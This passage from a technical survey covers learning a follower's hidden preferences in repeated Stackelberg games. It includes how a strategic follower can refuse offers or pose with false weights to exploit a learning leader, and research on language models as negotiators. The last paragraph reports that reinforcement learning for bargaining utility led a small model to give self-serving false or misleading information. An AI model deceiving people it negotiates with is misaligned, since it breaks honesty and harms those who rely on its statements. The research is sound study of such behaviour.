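With more parameters, the information is a matrix, and Chen and colleagues compare three ways to rank actions. The leader can maximise the total information, shrink the volume of the region of plausible parameters, or reduce the uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest. The third rule addresses the long, thin regions that are a problem for exact cuts. In simulations with three unknown parameters and 20 rounds, estimates varied less under all three rules than under random actions.

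Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that λ is known, that the parameters lie in a compact, convex set, and that the follower's behaviour after any single leader action is enough to identify the true parameters. This last assumption is reasonable in their simulated game, where the follower replies with a pair of continuous numbers. It fails for a leader who makes offers, because the acceptance rate of one offer is a single number and can't determine two or more unknown weights, so the leader has to vary its offers. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing the pair whose payoff difference past comparisons have covered least.

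Chen and colleagues also consider a leader that minimises its expected cost minus a bonus for information, with the bonus shrinking to zero over time. In 300 simulated games of 100 rounds, this leader got close to its best action sooner than one without the bonus, although the two ended up similar. In the fruit game, the leader's earnings also depend on where it does its learning. Testing 0.49 bananas with "cautious" earns about 0.06 less per round than the best offer with "bold", while testing it with "bold" earns 0.25 less.

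### Errors that do not depend on the gap

Sakaue studied a different kind of noise in November 2026. In each round, a learner sees a vector, predicts its weighted sum under d hidden weights, and is told whether the prediction was too high or too low. A leader that always makes its offer in the same objective faces this problem, with the offer as the prediction. Each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, however close the prediction is. If 20% of answers are flipped, κ is 0.6.

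Sakaue proves that the expected total error of the predictions is at most on the order of √d/κ², however long the game lasts, and that no method can do better when each answer is flipped independently. The learner doesn't need to know κ. Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider had earlier proved a bound of order d²⁵ and asked whether an efficient method could achieve a bound polynomial in d.

The proof bounds the expected total error E by comparing a lower and an upper bound on the learner's total progress. Correct answers outnumber flipped ones, so on average the learner's progress in a round is at least κ times its error. The online learning method behind the result limits total progress to the order of W + √(WE), where W is the width of the weight set, about √d here. Therefore κE is at most on the order of W + √(WE), so E is at most on the order of W/κ².

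This is consistent with the exponential bound for near-ties, because Ge and colleagues count every wrong prediction equally, however small the gap, whereas Sakaue adds up the sizes of the errors. A learner that keeps making small errors on a near-tie can therefore do well by Sakaue's measure while failing by Ge and colleagues'. The noise also differs between the two results. For a logit follower, κ falls to zero as the offer approaches the follower's threshold, so Sakaue's bound doesn't apply. The error in the estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so the total error over T rounds grows in proportion to √T.

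The table shows how many rounds a leader in the fruit game would need to locate the weights to within 0.01 with at least 95% confidence. For the flipped answers, the leader asks each binary-search question 13 times and takes the majority answer. For the logit follower, the leader knows λ and always makes the most informative offer.

| Follower | With offers | Without offers |
|---|---|---|
| never errs | 7 | impossible |
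| errs 20% of the time, whatever the gap | 91 | impossible |
| logit with λ = 8 | about 4,400 | about 50,000 |

Errors slow down a leader that can ask any question, but they help one whose questions are restricted, only if the leader knows how the error rate depends on the utility gap. Wu and colleagues' comparison with exact followers also concerns a harder problem, in which the leader doesn't initially know the payoff table.

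Sakaue's other result assumes nothing about how or why the follower errs, so it covers even deliberate mistakes. Suppose the follower's mistakes lose it S units of utility in total, and let K again be the largest distance between two payoff vectors on a menu. Prediction regret, measured against the follower's actual choices, is then at most on the order of KW + √(KWS). If the follower never errs, this is the earlier bound of KW. A logit follower in the fruit game without offers loses about 0.023 per round, so S grows in proportion to T and the bound in proportion to √T. The average regret per round therefore still shrinks to zero.

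## Followers who deceive or learn, and who gains

In the fruit game, the follower gets less as the leader learns more. An early offer of 1 banana for "help" gives the follower a utility of 1.48, while "keep" gives it 1. Once the leader knows the weights, it offers 0.4 bananas, and the follower gets exactly 1.00, the same as with no offer. The leader's utility rises from 1.16 to 1.40. A follower that always takes its best reply therefore gains only while the leader offers more than it needs to. In the binary search, it gains 0.48 from the first offer, 0.05 from the second and almost nothing after that.

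Srisawad and colleagues call the results of such offers mutually beneficial, since an accepted offer gives the follower at least as much as its best response. The incentive constraint guarantees this only for the action the leader has already chosen, and the leader can choose an action that lowers the follower's baseline. Suppose "keep" gave the follower (0.9, 0.6) after "bold" and still gave (1, 1) after "cautious". After "bold", "keep" would be worth 0.84 to the follower, so 0.2 bananas would be enough to get "help". The leader would get 1.48 and the follower 0.84. Without offers, the leader would play "cautious" and the follower would get 1, so the follower would be worse off in the game with offers even though it would accept every one.

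### Refusing a good offer

A follower that thinks ahead can do better by turning down offers it would like to accept. Srisawad and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their paper and add that a follower might also randomise its replies to hide its preferences.

Suppose the fruit follower, whose true weight on bananas is 0.8, poses as a follower with equal weights, which would need 1 banana to accept. If it refuses an offer of c bananas, with c between 0.4 and 1, it loses 0.8(c − 0.4) in that round. If the leader then settles on offering 1 banana, the follower gets 0.48 more in every later round than it would from a leader that knew its true weight. The leader still earns 1.16, compared with 1.00 without offers, so it has a reason to keep making the offer.

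The binary search is easy to fool in this way. The follower accepts the first offer of 1 banana and refuses the next six, which rise from 0.467 to 0.975. The leader then believes that w₁ is between 0.5 and 0.508, and it offers 1 banana in every later round. Over 40 rounds, the follower earns 16.3 more than it would by always playing "keep", while an honest follower would earn 0.7 more. The leader ends up with 40.04, almost the same as the 40 it would have earned without offers, because it lost 0.9 on each refusal. In a longer game, the leader would gain 0.16 per extra round from this follower and 0.40 from an honest one.

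The longEU⁺ rule, which is for endless games, reacts even more strongly. Its first offer is 0.665 bananas, and if the follower refuses, losing 0.21, the next offer is 0.991.

| Banana weight the leader infers | Bananas offered | Leader's utility | Follower's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the truth) | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 0.41 | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1.76 |
| no offers made | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

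The follower gains most by pretending that its weights are almost the same as the leader's, which are 0.4 and 0.6. The leader then keeps almost none of the gains from trade and might give up after the early refusals, so in practice the follower may want to leave it a little more. Pretending to have a banana weight below 0.4 would backfire, because the leader would switch to offering apples, which this follower hardly values.

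An algorithm can find useful false weights by trial and error. Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, describe a player that picks a weight vector from a short list, acts on it for a block of rounds, and scores the block by its true weights. The other players are also learning, so the player's behaviour affects what they do next. In a game with two equilibria, this player reached the one it preferred about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a player that always acted on fixed weights. The player aims to influence what others do, which can work even if nobody tries to infer its weights.

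### What a deceiver can take from the leader

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a leader that initially knows none of the follower's payoffs, so the follower can behave as if it had any payoff table it likes. In a version of the paper's example, the leader has two actions and may randomise between them. The leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The follower's first action gives it 1 if the leader plays its second action, and 0 otherwise. The follower's second action always gives it 0.1.

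A leader that knows this plays its first action 90% of the time. The follower is then indifferent and plays its first action, so the leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. Suppose instead that the follower behaves as if its second action always gave it 1. It then plays that action whenever the leader might play its own first action, and the leader concludes that it will get nothing whatever it does. If the leader settles on its second action, the follower can play its first and get 1 instead of 0.1. This outcome depends on how the leader breaks a tie, but Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can remove such ties at an arbitrarily small loss.

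Their general result is that the follower can bring about an outcome by deception if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can also compute its best lie efficiently, and the lie works whichever method the leader uses to learn.

A follower with hidden weights has less freedom to deceive, because the leader knows the payoff vectors and every answer must fit some weights in the simplex. This restriction doesn't help the leader in the fruit game, where the follower's best pose pushes the leader's payoff down to almost 1, its maximin payoff. It helps much more in the other game that Srisawad and colleagues designed, where a safe offer earns the leader 1.5 and the best offer earns 1.625. Every possible follower would accept the safe offer, so refusing it would expose the deception.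 No pose can therefore lower the leader's payoff by more than 0.125 per round, even though the leader's maximin payoff in that game is only 1.

### Patient followers

A follower that poses gives up utility early to get more later. Against the binary search, the fruit follower gives up 0.05 in round 2 and collects 0.48 per round from round 8 on. The pose would not be worthwhile if the follower valued each round at 60% or less of the one before.

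In 2022, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues found a method that keeps the leader's regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against followers that think ahead. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that this result requires the follower to discount the future more steeply than the leader does.

A leader can use such a difference in patience by waiting before it acts on an answer. Suppose the follower values each round at 90% of the previous one. An extra 0.48 in every round forever is worth 4.8 to it now, but less than 0.053 if it starts 43 rounds later. Refusing an offer of 0.467 bananas loses the follower 0.053, so a delay of that length removes the incentive to refuse. Refusing 0.404 bananas loses it only 0.003, and the delay would have to be 70 rounds. The follower loses very little by lying about near-ties,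 which are the comparisons a leader needs for a precise estimate.

If the two players are equally patient, delay does not help. A seller who repeatedly faces one buyer with a fixed valuation, and who knows only the distribution that valuation came from, cannot earn more by adjusting prices than by charging the best one-round price every time. This is because the buyer anticipates how each purchase will affect later prices and holds back. Albert and colleagues call this well-known result the No Learning Theorem.

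Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They consider games with random payoff tables, in which the leader knows how likely each type of follower is and commits in advance to how it will react to each choice the follower makes. They prove that the probability that learning helps the leader approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows, even though the follower is fully strategic. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but a simple policy that learns only in the first few rounds came close to it in simulations. The proof concerns the leader's average payoff across types. Albert and colleagues contrast it with work by Balseiro and colleagues on a principal that cares about the worst case, for whom a fixed mechanism is already best.

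The fruit game illustrates how learning can help. Suppose the leader commits to the following plan:

1. In the first round, it plays "cautious" and offers 0.665 bananas for "help".
2. If the follower accepts, it plays "bold" with the same offer in every later round.
3. If the follower refuses, it plays "cautious" and never makes another offer.

The follower has no reason to lie, because its own payoffs are the same after "cautious" and "bold" and its answer can't make the offer larger. If all weights are equally likely, 37% of followers accept, and the leader averages about 1.11 per round after the first. The most it could average by repeating one action and one banana offer throughout is 1.04. Against the follower with a banana weight of 0.8, the leader earns 1.29 and the follower gets 1.21. The leader's 1.29 is less than it would earn from an honest follower whose weights it knew, but more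 than the 1.16 it gets from one that pretends to have different weights.

The plan depends on the leader keeping its word. After an acceptance, the leader will be tempted to try 0.5 bananas, and a follower that expects this has a reason to refuse 0.665. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. In the standard example, a worker produces less than they could in the first period so that the employer doesn't set a higher target in the second.

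### Deception on a budget

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure deception by how much the follower sacrifices for it. Their follower has one hidden number, its type, and replies with a continuous action that the leader sees with some random noise. It knows in advance how the leader will turn observations into estimates. Let C_T be the most that the follower can lose in total, over T rounds, by departing from its best response. They show that the lowest regret the leader can guarantee is on the order of

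max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

For an honest follower, C_T is zero and only the log T term remains. This term comes from noise, because the squared error of an average of t observations is proportional to 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds. If the follower can sacrifice even a small fixed amount in every round, C_T grows in proportion to T, and so does the leader's regret.

The lower limit follows from an imitation argument. Suppose one type of follower would like the leader to mistake it for a second, nearby type. It can shift all its replies by a constant so that the leader sees exactly what it would see from the second type. If the leader learns the second type accurately, the imitation succeeds, so the first type will use it. The leader therefore can't learn both types accurately. The leader can achieve the best possible rate without knowing the budget by correcting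 each observation for the influence of its own last estimate and then averaging all the corrected observations.

Some deception can even help a leader that uses a poor estimation method. In one example, the leader's estimates average only 46% of the true value, while the follower wants them to be three times the true value. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the follower raises the average to about 48%, and the leader's regret per round falls slightly, from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01, regret rises to 0.1546 because the follower's distorted actions now directly hurt the leader more than the better estimates help.

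The leader in the fruit game is much more vulnerable to deception than the leader in this setting. By refusing six offers, the follower gives up only 1.9 in total, yet the leader then loses 0.24 in every later round. A fixed amount of deception therefore makes regret grow in proportion to T. This happens because an exact cut never restores the weights it has removed, whereas an average dilutes old lies.

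A leader that keeps testing smaller offers reduces what the follower gains from the pose. For example, it might occasionally play "cautious" with an offer of 0.9 bananas instead of "bold" with 1. To keep up the pose, the follower has to refuse. It then gets 1 instead of 1.48, while the leader gets 1 instead of 1.16, so the follower loses three times as much as the leader in each test. But even if half of all rounds were tests, the follower would average 1.24, which is more than the 1.00 it would get by being honest.

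### Followers that are still learning

A follower may also pick a worse reply because it is still learning what its replies are worth. The usual assumption is that such a follower has no regret, meaning that its average payoff eventually matches what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. This guarantees little about its choice in any particular round, so the leader has to repeat each offer.

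Suppose the leader makes the same offer for N rounds, and the follower gains g more from the better of its two replies than from the other. Its regret is then g times the number of rounds in which it picks the worse reply. If its regret is at most C√N for some constant C, it picks the worse reply at most C√N/g times. Once N reaches 16C²/g², that is at most a quarter of the rounds, so the leader can infer that the more frequent reply is the better one. For an offer of 0.467 bananas, g is about 0.053, so with C = 1 the leader needs 5,625 rounds to learn this. A follower that always picks the better reply would reveal it in one round.

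Yorulmaz and Başar build their search on this calculation. They can't compute g because it depends on the threshold they are looking for. Instead, at each step they test two payments, one a quarter of the way in from each end of the current range. At least one of the two is far enough from the threshold to produce a clear answer, and the range shrinks by at least a sixth.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) had already shown that a principal with no initial knowledge can learn every agent's utility differences to within ε at the same 1/ε² rate. With a single agent, the principal chooses payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent chooses actions to maximize it. The 2026 result reduces how quickly the number of rounds grows with the size of the game. For one agent with M actions, the bound falls from the order of M³/ε² to M/ε², a hundredfold reduction for ten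 actions. The 2026 result also extends to games with several stages. The 1/ε² rate can't be improved in the worst case.

These results assume that an agent keeps a separate memory for each situation the mediator labels as new, so it starts learning afresh in each test. An agent that carried over habits from earlier tests could give misleading answers for a long time. Steering the players is also slow. In Yorulmaz and Başar's method, average payments over T rounds shrink in proportion to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, and T^(−1/8) is still about 0.18 after a million rounds.

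Payments can stop a learner from hiding its preferences. The impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues concerns a player that can't pay the learner. They construct two games that look the same to this player but require different actions. The learner can behave identically in both for long enough to hide which game it is in and still have no regret, so the player loses a fixed amount per round in one of them. With payments, if utilities lie between 0 and 1, paying 2 for an action makes it better than every alternative by at least 1, and a learner that kept ignoring the payment would have large regret. The principal can then lower the payment to find the point at which the learner switches.

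The first player can also deceive the learner. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies an opponent that assumes past play predicts future play and picks the action that would have done best against that past play. In one of the paper's games, a player that announces a fixed random strategy can earn at most 0 on average. A player that alternates between two actions earns 1 in about every other round, because the opponent keeps preparing for the action it has just seen. In other games, such deception gains nothing. Approximating the best deceptive sequence is NP-hard in general. This trick doesn't work on a Stackelberg follower, because the follower sees the leader's action and offer before it replies.

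### Language models as negotiators

Experiments with language models test two separate abilities, inferring the other side's weights and profiting from them. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues, giving each agent private weights that added up to 100. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time, after about six turns. When asked to name their partner's top priority, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their deals lost 20.5% of the available joint value, compared with 24.1% for a random package that both sides would accept. Each negotiation had one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and 77% of the deals did not include that outcome.

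Part of the problem was that the models projected their own preferences onto others. Li and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part, and varied only that model's preference weights. It identified the partner's top priority 67% of the time when its weights matched the partner's, and 52% of the time when they were the inverse. A leader in the fruit game that projected its own weights onto the follower would see nothing to gain from trading.

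*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the same habit in Gemini agents that competed for a shared resource without knowing each other's valuations. Each agent assumed that the others valued the resource as it did. In a two-agent game, after a prompt explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, the agents cut their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. If both bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, for example, each earns 0.90 instead of 0.50. The agents cooperated less when market results contradicted their assumption about each other's valuations.

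When the seller knew the buyer's priorities in the car sales studied by Cosentino and colleagues, the seller's utility fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal deal. These are averages over 100 negotiations per condition. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined utility rose from 1.096 to 1.148, but the buyer received all of the increase. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

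Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on six bargaining and scheduling tasks. Its average utility reached 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 78% of cases, compared with 3% before training. Of the two skills the researchers examined, inferring the other side's preferences and predicting its next action, only the second predicted how well a negotiation would go. This agrees with the theory, in which the preference weights matter only for predicting replies.

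Agents that update probabilities explicitly seem to benefit more from what they infer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o agents and purpose-built Bayesian agents, and found that the Bayesian agents captured the most surplus. The GPT-4o agents did about as well as people, but they made concessions to win acceptance, while people tended to insist on fairness. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which also used a Bayesian benchmark, more capable models captured more of the available surplus in supply contracts and more reliably avoided deals that left them worse off.

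All these settings differ from the leader's problem in ways that make inference harder. Both sides usually make proposals, and most of the agents also talk to each other. A negotiation typically ends with a single deal, so an agent can't test a long series of offers on the same partner. What the other side says may also be false, though the estimation method of Konishi and colleagues assumes that everyone speaks sincerely. By contrast, the leader in the basic game relies only on the follower's choices, knows both payoff tables and can repeat an offer as often as it likes. Several of the models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

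A language model has already learned in training the kind of deception that could mislead a learning leader. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five language models in bargaining with incomplete information and found that the uninformed side tended to gain, so the informed agents were not exploiting what they knew. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the utility it obtained in bargaining. Across several training set-ups, it began to give self-serving false or misleading information.
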